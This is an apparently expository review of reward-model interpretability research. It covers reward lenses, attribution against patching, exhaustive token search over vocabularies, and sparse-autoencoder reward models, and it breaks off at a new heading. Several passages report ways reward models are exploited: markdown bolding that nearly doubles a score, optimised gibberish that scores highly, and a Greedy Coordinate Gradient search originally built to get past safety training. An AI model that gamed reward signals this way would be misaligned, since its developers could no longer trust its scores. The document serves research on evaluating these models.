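The reward lens applies w to the residual stream after every layer. For a pair of responses, this gives a gap between their scores after each layer. Nadaf recorded the depth at which the gap first reached half its final value, where 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth over the pairs.

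| | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the preference becomes visible along w only in the last few layers. In ArmoRM, it appears earlier, at a depth that varies much more between pairs. Nadaf attributes this difference to ArmoRM's multi-objective head.

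ArmoRM's training history makes that unlikely. Wang and colleagues started from an ordinary reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss and froze all its layers while they trained the 19 ratings and the gate, so the layers never adapted to the new head. (The new head still raised the model's *RewardBench* score from 83.6 to 89.0, so the frozen layers already held useful information that the old head had not used.) The averaged direction could explain the difference, and so could the different training of the two models' layers.

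The measure may also be partly responsible. It records the first layer where the gap crosses the halfway mark, and when the final gap is small, random fluctuations can push it past that mark in early layers. The four ArmoRM categories are consistent with this, since a smaller final gap always comes with an earlier recorded depth.

Even in Skywork, where the preference appears late, earlier layers could already identify the better response and store the result in directions that w doesn't read. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found something similar in language models that give verdicts on responses. Patching the residual stream could change a verdict at an earlier layer than the first one where a lens could read it.

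Nadaf also compared the shape of the two models' curves on one pair per category and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. But any two curves that stay low and rise towards the end will correlate strongly. Both models are built on versions of Llama 3, so their agreement is weak evidence about other model families.

### The last MLPs dominate attribution

For each pair, Nadaf ranked the components by the size of their contributions. In both models, the MLP in the last layer (layer 31, counting from zero) was in the top ten for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the three large categories. In Skywork, the MLP in layer 30 was in the top ten almost as often. ArmoRM was less regular, and for the safety pairs its second most frequent component was the MLP in layer 12, which was in the top ten for 139 pairs.

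Skywork's top ten components were also nearly the same for every category, with any two lists sharing nine or ten. In ArmoRM, any two lists shared six to eight. Nadaf concludes that Skywork uses one set of components for all kinds of preference, while ArmoRM uses more specialised ones. Attribution can't establish this, because it counts only the components that write along w. If Skywork processed factuality and safety in different early layers but passed both results through the same final MLPs, its lists would look the same.

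### Attribution against patching

To test whether the components with large contributions also matter causally, Nadaf took the first pair in each of three categories. He ran the model on the preferred response and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on the rejected response. He then ranked the 64 layers by how much the score changed and used rank correlation to compare this ranking with the one from attribution. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders are identical.

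| | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the two methods picked out opposite ends of the network:

| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | attention 0 (6.09) |

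Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. On the correctness pair, patching attention layers in the first half of the network had a larger effect, with the largest (15.75) at layer 11.

The paper analyses 695 pairs per model, but this comparison uses only three. Three of the six correlations are negative with p-values below 0.05. Those p-values treat the 64 layers as independent measurements, which they aren't, and they don't measure whether another pair would give the same result. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, an ordinary correlation on the raw values was +0.42, compared with +0.13 for the ranks, so a few extreme layers can change the result. Nadaf says that the individual figures are only point estimates but considers the overall conclusion robust. The sample is probably small because patching is slow. Patching all the layers takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 100 pairs would take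 two days on one GPU, while attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair.

### Why both measures can be right

A toy network with three components shows how attribution and patching can disagree without either being wrong. Its hidden state has two entries, a flag and a running score, and the head reads only the running score.

- Component A, early in the network, sets the flag to 1 if the response answers the question and leaves it at 0 otherwise.
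- Component B adds 3 to the running score of any grammatical response.
- Component C, at the end, adds twice the flag to the running score.

Both responses are grammatical, but only the preferred one answers the question. It therefore scores 3 + 2 = 5, and the rejected one scores 3.

| | Contribution to the preferred score | Contribution to the gap | Drop when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
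| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A never writes to the score, so its attribution is zero, but patching it sets the flag to 0 and removes the whole gap. B makes the largest contribution to the preferred response's score, yet patching it changes nothing because it does the same for both responses. The rank correlation between the first column and the last is −0.87. The correlation between the contributions to the gap and the last column is +0.5, so the result depends heavily on which kind of attribution a researcher compares with patching.

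C is the last component, so its contribution to the gap must equal its patching effect, because the change can't affect any later component. The same should be true of the last MLP in Skywork, but Nadaf's figures for that MLP are inconsistent with this.

### Does redundancy explain the gap?

Nadaf's explanation is that the residual stream is redundant, so parallel paths make up for the loss of a late MLP, but nothing later in the network can recover what the early layers provide.

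Language models do have backup components of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found them when whole attention layers were removed, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found them when single attention heads were removed. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the original loss. But it came from later parts of the network, and after Skywork's last MLP only the final normalisation and the reward head remain.

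The normalisation can partly compensate for an ablation. Ablating a component usually makes the residual stream shorter, which lowers S and enlarges everything that remains, as in the example with 9.18 above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured. However, S would have to fall by 28 per cent to hide a contribution of 5.60 to a score of 20. That seems unlikely when the MLP's output is replaced with its output on another response, which should be of similar size.

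If S barely changes, patching the last MLP must change the score by that MLP's contribution to the gap. So an attribution of 5.60 and a patching effect near zero can both be right only if the 5.60 is not a contribution to the gap, or if the patch never changed the last token.

The first possibility is that the last MLP behaves like component B in the toy network, adding 5.60 points to the preferred response's score and nearly as much to the rejected one's. Nadaf's software can report contributions to a single score or to the gap between the two, and he doesn't specify in the paper which he used for this comparison.

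The second possibility is how the software handles responses of different lengths. According to Nadaf's appendix, it copies activations position by position until the shorter text ends. Suppose the preferred text has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 80. The patch then overwrites the first 80 positions of the preferred text and leaves its last token, the only one the head reads, unchanged. An MLP processes each token separately, so patching the last MLP would have no effect. Patching the MLP in layer 30 could affect the last token only through the one remaining attention layer. This would produce the near-zero effects in the late MLPs. This explanation requires the preferred response to be longer, which is plausible if GPT-4 Turbo wrote it and Alpaca wrote the other.

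The same procedure would cause a lot of damage in the early layers. Both texts begin with the same prompt, where swapping changes nothing, but after that the positions hold different words. Patching the first MLP replaces its output for each word of one response with its output for an unrelated word of the other, and every later layer computes from the mixture. That would explain the large effect of 30.31. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patched output typically lies between the two unpatched ones. The scores in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differ by only 6.4 on average, so a change of 30.31 probably put the score far outside that range. The first MLP's high rank may therefore show only that scrambling the text lowers the score.

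If the preferred response is shorter, the patch does reach the last token, but it inserts a vector from the middle of the rejected response. The model learned to score only the ends of responses, so the vector's effect is hard to interpret. reward-lens includes a tool that flags patched activations unlike those in normal runs, but Nadaf doesn't report using it here.

For the MLPs in layers 29 and 30, another cause may be that later components erase their output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that this kind of erasure happens in a small language model and can make attribution misleading. Patching an MLP whose output is later erased has little effect, even if its attribution is large. Like redundancy, erasure can't apply to the last MLP.

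A better test would compare patching effects with contributions to the gap over many pairs of responses with the same number of tokens. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching*, a widely used patching tool, also recommends equal token counts. The last MLP would serve as a check. If its patching effect and its contribution differed by more than the change in S could explain, something would be wrong with the method.

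Nadaf's advice to use attribution for exploration and confirm important results by patching is still sound. But these figures may largely reflect how he swapped activations, so it is still unknown how closely attribution and patching agree in real reward models.

### Concept directions and bias probes

Nadaf also looked for directions for six concepts. For each concept, he collected pairs of responses in which one had more of a quality, such as formality, than the other. He averaged the differences between their hidden states and scaled the average to length one. He measured this direction's alignment with w by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. He then added multiples of the concept direction to the hidden state and measured the slope, the change in score per unit added.

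| Concept | Skywork: alignment | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: alignment | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so Skywork's alignments are well above chance. Skywork's score also rose almost perfectly linearly as Nadaf added more of each direction. He takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts as linear directions.

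The straight lines follow from the design of the experiment. By default, the software adds the direction v after the final layer, where only the normalisation and the head are left. Adding α·v there changes the score by α·(w·v)/S, apart from a small change in S. Any direction, even a random one, therefore gives a nearly straight line whose slope is the alignment multiplied by a constant. Skywork's six slopes are all between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment, so they add almost no information beyond the alignment. In ArmoRM the ratio of slope to alignment varies from 0.05 to 0.10, which could happen if Nadaf took the alignment from the averaged direction and the slope from the model's actual score. Adding the directions in an earlier layer would be a better test, because the later layers could then respond to them.

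Skywork's reward direction also aligns about equally with confidence and hedging, which is odd because they are near opposites. The six directions probably share some general quality that distinguishes the examples, such as how complete the response is.

Nadaf's bias probes give the opposite result on Skywork. Each probe is a minimal pair, such as a hedged answer and a confident one with the same content. He reports the results as Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by its standard deviation.

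| Concept direction | Alignment with w | Closest bias probe | Cohen's d | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +0.34 | flattering agreement with a false claim | −5.82 | 2 |
| Verbosity | +0.32 | same content at three to four times the length | −1.13 | 3 |
| Confidence | +0.26 | authoritative tone | −2.08 | 2 |

In all three cases, the direction suggests that Skywork rewards the property, while the probe suggests that Skywork penalises it. Nadaf discusses only the first case, and proposes that Skywork rewards agreement on substance but penalises flattery. That may be right, but the conflict over verbosity and confidence suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the concept directions don't isolate the properties they are named after.

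There are also too few probes to settle the matter. With two pairs, d depends mostly on how similar the two changes in score are. If the score falls by 1.0 on one pair and 1.4 on the other, d is about −4, the same as if it falls by 0.10 and 0.14. ArmoRM's d of −11.92 for flattery therefore doesn't mean that it penalises flattery heavily. Nadaf also highlights that Skywork penalises markdown formatting (−0.95) while ArmoRM rewards it (+0.91). With two pairs each, values at least that far from zero would turn up by chance about 40 per cent of the time. He recommends at least 30 pairs per property, which would be quick to run, since the whole set of probes takes about five minutes.

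## Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Nadaf's bias probes used a few hand-written pairs of answers, so they could test only properties he had already thought of. If answers are limited to one token, a researcher can score every possible answer instead. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models, including the two Nadaf analysed. They call the method exhaustive token search.

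"Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens" gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. Six of the models were built on Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. The tokens include words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of computer code and emoji. The paper calls the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal. Scoring every token finds the exact best and worst one-token responses, but Gemma has about 65 billion possible two-token responses, far too many to score.

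### Love and freedom

These are the extremes for two reward models, both called GRMs, from the same developer.

| | Based on Gemma 2 (2B) | Based on Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | LOVE, felicity, sonder, Wonder, HOPE | freedom, LOVE, LIFE, CONNECTION, imagination |
| Lowest | words for sexual violence, slurs, "Hitler" | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

Some of the ranking has nothing to do with values. The Llama-based model gives "love" 2.28 and "LOVE" 3.25, so capitalising the word raises its score by 0.97. "Freedom", in lowercase, scores only 0.11 higher than "LOVE".

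To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million comparisons from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The comparisons covered about 7,500 items, including sliced bread and the Holocaust. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so two models typically ordered more than a fifth of pairs differently. The average between a reward model and the website's users was only 0.29. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

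The choice of base model, the language model a reward model starts from, explained about 27 per cent of the variation in how closely two reward models' token rankings agreed. But its effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero once the regression also included size, developer and *RewardBench* rank. These factors overlap, since the three Gemma models with 27 billion parameters all ranked in the top five, and ten existing models were too few to separate the factors' effects.

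### Good answers, bad answers and framing

In all ten models, most tokens score low and a few score much higher. Most of the vocabulary is a poor answer to any question, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the models distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. Better evidence comes from words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply with the rating among positive words than among negative ones.

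The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, though only five models showed the effect. Christian and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people focus more on an option's merits when choosing and more on its faults when rejecting. A simpler explanation is that the models distinguish most finely among plausible answers. "Joy" and "kindness" are both wrong answers to the "worst" prompt, so there is little reason to give them different scores.

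They also suggest, but did not test, that asking raters only which response is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same whether raters pick the better response or the worse one, so any effect would have to come from raters choosing differently depending on the question.

Some tokens score similarly on the "best" and "worst" prompts. Code fragments score low on both, while "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" score high on both. A policy trained on such scores could learn to give a noncommittal answer to either question.

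### Common words

Christian and colleagues found that more frequent English words tended to score higher. Common words are also more positive on average, so they repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant effect.

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Sentiment held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
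| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment explains much of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst". The unexplained part could matter in training because the KL penalty already favours words that the starting model uses often, and a reward model that overvalues common words would push the policy further in the same direction. Christian and colleagues think this may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots, but they did not train a policy to test this.

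### Identity groups

Several models gave very low scores to words for minority groups. When Christian and colleagues added each token's scores for "best" and "worst", the five lowest totals in the Gemma-based GRM were for "Jews", "Africans", "jewish", "Asians" and "blacks". A model should give a low score to an answer that calls Jews the worst thing ever. A group of people is also an odd answer to the "greatest" prompt, but that hardly justifies scoring it below almost every other token, including many meaningless fragments.

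The website's data show the same problem with a neutral phrase.

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

"Universe" has an average rank of 320, which is still in the top 5 per cent, but "Black people" falls in the bottom eighth. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Christian and colleagues suspect that mentions of identity groups are overrepresented in the unsafe responses that raters rejected, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the mention itself. Hate-speech classifiers are known to make this mistake. The training data is poorly documented, so the explanation is hard to check.

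### Searching for longer answers

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm developed to find text that gets past a language model's safety training. It starts from a string of fixed length, such as "x x x", and uses the gradient of the score to identify promising token swaps. It then scores those candidates and repeats from the better ones. The search finds high-scoring strings but doesn't guarantee that they are the best.

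They ran the search on the Gemma-based GRM. For the "greatest" prompt, it found "LOVE" in markdown bold (between two pairs of asterisks), which scored 9.0. "LOVE" alone scores about 4.6, so the asterisks nearly double the score without changing the answer. The longer high-scoring strings were praise for love or statements that the question was subjective, and were often ungrammatical. One ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The lowest-scoring strings were mostly code. "Jews" appeared in low-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" prompts.

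### Agency and communion

In January 2026, Christian and colleagues returned to the contrast between love and freedom. Psychologists distinguish agency, which is pursuing individual goals, from communion, which is forming and keeping relationships. A published dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "ability" for agency and "family" and "friendship" for communion. These lists let the researchers compare groups of words instead of picking striking examples.

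They tested ten leading reward models on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combines three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good" in the first half), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a one-word answer. The prompts therefore test whether the result holds across different wordings, but they cover only two questions.

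On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. If the models simply scored certain words highly, they would do so whatever the question, and the differences would not reverse. Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral values. For three of them (authority, loyalty and sanctity), the difference between the model families had the same direction on both kinds of prompt, so it is harder to interpret as a difference in values.

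The effect sizes for agency and communion were between 0.40 and 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61 per cent of the time.

The difference is moderate on average, but optimisation selects for the highest scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. Both families therefore have more communion words than agency words at the top of the list, and Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based ones.

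### The implicit reward between two models

The same difference appears before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to each word as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher on positive prompts and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the chat versions and the original pretrained models.

They then expressed the whole difference between two language models as a reward. Call the starting model π₁ and the trained model π₂. Solving the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised training for the reward r gives

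r(x, y) = β·[log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The log-probability ratio is therefore an implicit reward that would turn π₁ into π₂ if training reached the optimum. The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it shows which answers would need higher rewards to turn Gemma into Llama.

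In practice, rare tokens swamp the raw ratio. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | log q − log p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.3 | −0.56 |
| a code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 | 0.00000005 |

The code fragment has by far the largest ratio, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues solved this by multiplying the ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

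weighted score = ½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

A token now needs both a large ratio and a reasonable chance of appearing to score highly. The weighted score measures how visible each difference would be in the models' answers. It is no longer the reward in the derivation, and training on it would not turn Gemma into Llama.

To test the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score recovered those words better than most of the seven alternatives they tried. One alternative did equally well, but its ranking depended on which model came first. The test was fairly easy because the fine-tuned model gave almost no other answers.

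On the "greatest" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The gap could grow even if larger models don't have more distinct values, because a larger Gemma model that is more certain of "Love" leaves less probability for "Freedom".

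### Same data, different base model

The existing reward models differ in size and training as well as in base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They ran exhaustive token search every 1,000 training steps.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then stayed roughly constant. Training moved agency words such as "choice" up the Gemma-based model's ranking and communion words such as "families" up the Llama-based model's. But the Llama-based model still ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based one did.

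More data reduced the gap. In further models trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap. The source of the data mattered little. Training used LoRA instead of full training, so the number could be different for other methods.

There were two exceptions. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and Llama's remained after training on 106,000 comparisons. The GRMs also showed a large gap, even though their developers had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. GRM training keeps the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. If so, ordinary reward training would leave a smaller contrast than the one between "LOVE" and "freedom" in the two GRMs.

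It is hard to say whether a preference for communion is spurious, because there is no correct balance between love and freedom. But we can learn from the controlled runs without settling that question. Differences between raters can't explain why two models trained on the same comparisons rank these words differently. Probably few comparisons in the data bear on this choice, so training leaves much of the base model's ranking in place.

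### Does this apply to full-length responses?

Policies rarely answer in one word, and reward models train mostly on much longer responses. Scoring single words could therefore exaggerate the role of the base model. Preference training may have corrected the base model's bias in ordinary responses but had little effect on it in one-word answers, because the training data contained so few of them.

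Christian and colleagues reply that the results hold across all 54 prompts and that the earlier search for longer strings found similar patterns. The consistency across prompts doesn't address the objection, because every prompt asks for a single word. The search for longer strings is more relevant, but it covered only one Gemma-based model, so it couldn't compare base models. It also produced text that no policy would normally write.

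Scores for short texts can also be a poor guide to scores for longer ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) examined nonsense responses that had been optimised against a Llama-based reward model. The responses had negative scores on average when cut to their first few hundred tokens. They averaged about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below the 17.5 for GPT-5's real answers, but exceeded 30 at 2,048 tokens. These are extreme cases, but they show that a long response can score very differently from its parts.

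Some evidence from trained policies suggests that the base model has a lasting influence. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what someone should say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two methods. Qwen gave more weight than Llama to being informative in every combination of dataset and method. Most of the change in these weights came in the first quarter of training, and the two models generally did not converge.

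Every run that used a reward model used ArmoRM, so the lasting difference came from the policies' own base models. The answers were also multiple choice, so the runs don't show what happens in longer text. Christian and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to train one policy against a Llama-based reward model and a copy of it against a Gemma-based one, then compare their ordinary responses.

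### What pairwise benchmarks miss

Exhaustive token search found the high scores for "sonder" and the low scores for identity groups without anyone having to suspect them first. A pairwise benchmark such as *RewardBench* covers only the responses its developers chose, and it can't reveal a preference between "love" and "freedom" because neither answer is wrong.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, but 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A reward model does well on these prompts if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and keeps the differences among the correct answers small. This test can detect an arbitrary preference for "red" over "green", but someone has to list the correct answers first, and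 the benchmark score doesn't show which answer the model scores highest.

Comparing base models can reveal other biases too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward models trained from different base models with the same pipeline. The biases it studies include sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models.

Malik and colleagues also found that RLHF can work much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so they recommend using the same family for both. But this could compound an inherited bias. A Gemma policy already gives communion words a high probability, and a Gemma-based reward model would tend to raise it further.

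## Sparse features inside reward models

Exhaustive token search can find unsuspected preferences, but only in answers of about a word. Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for unsuspected features in ordinary responses. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained early versions on small Pythia language models before and after RLHF to infer what the training had rewarded. Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders directly to reward models, and one group built one into the reward model itself.

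### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, a hidden state h is a list of 4,096 numbers. A common type of sparse autoencoder, called TopK, processes h in three steps.

1. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector c from h and takes the dot product of the result with each of, say, 65,536 learned patterns.
2. The sparsity rule keeps the largest 192 of these numbers and sets the others to zero. The numbers that remain are the features' activations, z.
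3. The decoder gives each feature i a direction dᵢ in the space of hidden states and adds up the active ones to get an approximation of h:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The directions form the dictionary. The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ, and training adjusts the patterns, the directions and c to minimize its squared length. Other designs replace the fixed limit on the number of active features with a penalty on their total activation, added to the training loss.

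A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions can be written as a combination of 65,536 directions in infinitely many ways. The sparsity rule makes the network use directions that recur across many texts, and researchers hope these correspond to properties a person would recognise. But the loss neither requires this nor involves the score. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts in which it is most active, or have a language model read them and describe the feature.

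### From features to a score

If the autoencoder sits just before a linear head, the score splits into features. Substituting ĥ + e for h gives

score = w·h + b = Σ zᵢ·(w·dᵢ) + w·e + constant

Each feature has weight w·dᵢ and contributes its activation times that weight to the score. The error term w·e is the part of the score that no feature explains. It can matter even when the reconstruction is good, because the head uses only one direction and the error may lie along it.

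Suppose a reward model compares two answers to a question about mending a bicycle tyre. The numbers below are invented, and the constant is left out because it is the same for both answers.

| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Activation in B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Bulleted list | 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
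| Praise for the user | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cites a source | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error term | – | – | – | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | 2.5 | 2.7 |

B wins by 0.2 points. The four features put it ahead by 0.5, and the error term takes back 0.3.

The "cites a source" feature has a weight of zero, so it has no effect on this score, even though its activation could correlate with preference across a whole dataset because people may prefer answers that cite sources. The praise feature has a nonzero weight, but setting it to zero would still leave B ahead. Setting the weight of the bulleted list feature to zero would put A ahead by one point.

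A researcher can make three claims about a feature: that it correlates with preference, that it has weight in the reward head, and that changing it changes the ranking. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a feature when another is false.

Most sparse autoencoders are trained on a middle layer, where the formula doesn't apply. Later layers process each feature differently depending on the rest of the text, so a feature has no single weight, and its direct contribution may differ from its effect, as with attribution and patching.

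### A reward model that scores features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* by giving the head only the features as input. They build their model, SARM (first released in August 2025), in two stages.

They first ran a Llama 3 model on about 50 million sentences of web text and trained a TopK autoencoder on its hidden states halfway up the network. They used only the last token of each sentence, reasoning that it holds more of the overall meaning than the tokens before it. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and the decoder, froze the encoder, and attached a linear head to the features. Finally, they trained the head and the remaining language model layers on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The score is

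score = Σ zᵢ·wᵢ

SARM's score breaks down exactly into feature contributions, with no error term, because the head does not receive the part of the hidden state that the features miss. Anyone can read off a feature's weight and its contribution to the score for a given response.

Whether the features mean what their names suggest is another matter. The layers below the encoder kept changing during preference training, and nothing in that training rewards them for keeping the features interpretable. Zhang and colleagues did name the features afterwards, so the names at least describe the finished model. They ran SARM on a separate preference dataset, collected the passages in which each feature was active, and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. Four of their examples are:

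| Feature | GPT-4o's description | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| 60427 | ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| 13950 | derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| 17289 | harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The signs are what one would hope for, but some of the passages don't fit the descriptions. One of the three printed for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. If the feature responds to such lines in general, then SARM is rewarding a polite formula, and the feature is spurious despite its description. One passage for "derogatory and offensive" is advice on living frugally and using aliases to avoid attention, which is suspicious but not derogatory or offensive.

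The weights are also hard to interpret without the features' activations, which the examples don't include. A weight of 0.0008 could matter a lot if the feature's activation is typically 500, but hardly at all if it is typically 1.

### Does SARM's accuracy support its features?

SARM does well on *RewardBench 2*, whose overall score averages the scores from six categories. One of these, "Ties", consists of prompts with several correct answers.

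| Model | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM (4.3B parameters) | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 92.9 | 72.5 |
| SARM, random encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Skywork (8B) | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |

Skywork, one of the two models Nadaf analysed, was trained on the same dataset as SARM. SARM scores higher with about half the layers, so making the score a sum of sparse features need not reduce accuracy. The smaller versions of SARM, made from a 3-billion-parameter model, scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

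High accuracy is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, though. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, above ArmoRM's 66.5. The layers below can evidently learn to work with almost any encoder. About half of the trained encoder's improvement over the random one comes from the small Ties category. A comparison with the same half-depth model and an ordinary linear head would be more informative, but the main results don't include one.

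### Changing a weight by hand

Because each feature has its own weight, a developer could in principle adjust SARM's preferences without retraining it. To test this with safety, Zhang and colleagues found the feature whose activation best separated preferred from rejected responses in a safety dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in *RewardBench 2*. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other responses, taken together, hardly changed.

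They conclude that the features are causally controllable, but even a meaningless feature would pass their test. In a linear head, multiplying a feature's weight by a constant always changes the score of every response in which the feature is active, and changes no others. The experiment also shows that this feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts and seldom elsewhere, which is useful to know but is only a correlation.

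The comparison group may also make the edit look more selective than it is. It combines rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses to prompts about mathematics, facts and other subjects. If the edit also raised the scores of some rejected safety responses, the rest of the group could hide the change. Counting how many pairs of responses to the same prompt changed order would be a natural test, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this. SARM shows the weight of each feature, which few other reward models can do, and gives examples of features that correlate with preference. It doesn't show whether editing a feature improves the ranking.

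### Safety features and the data that teaches them

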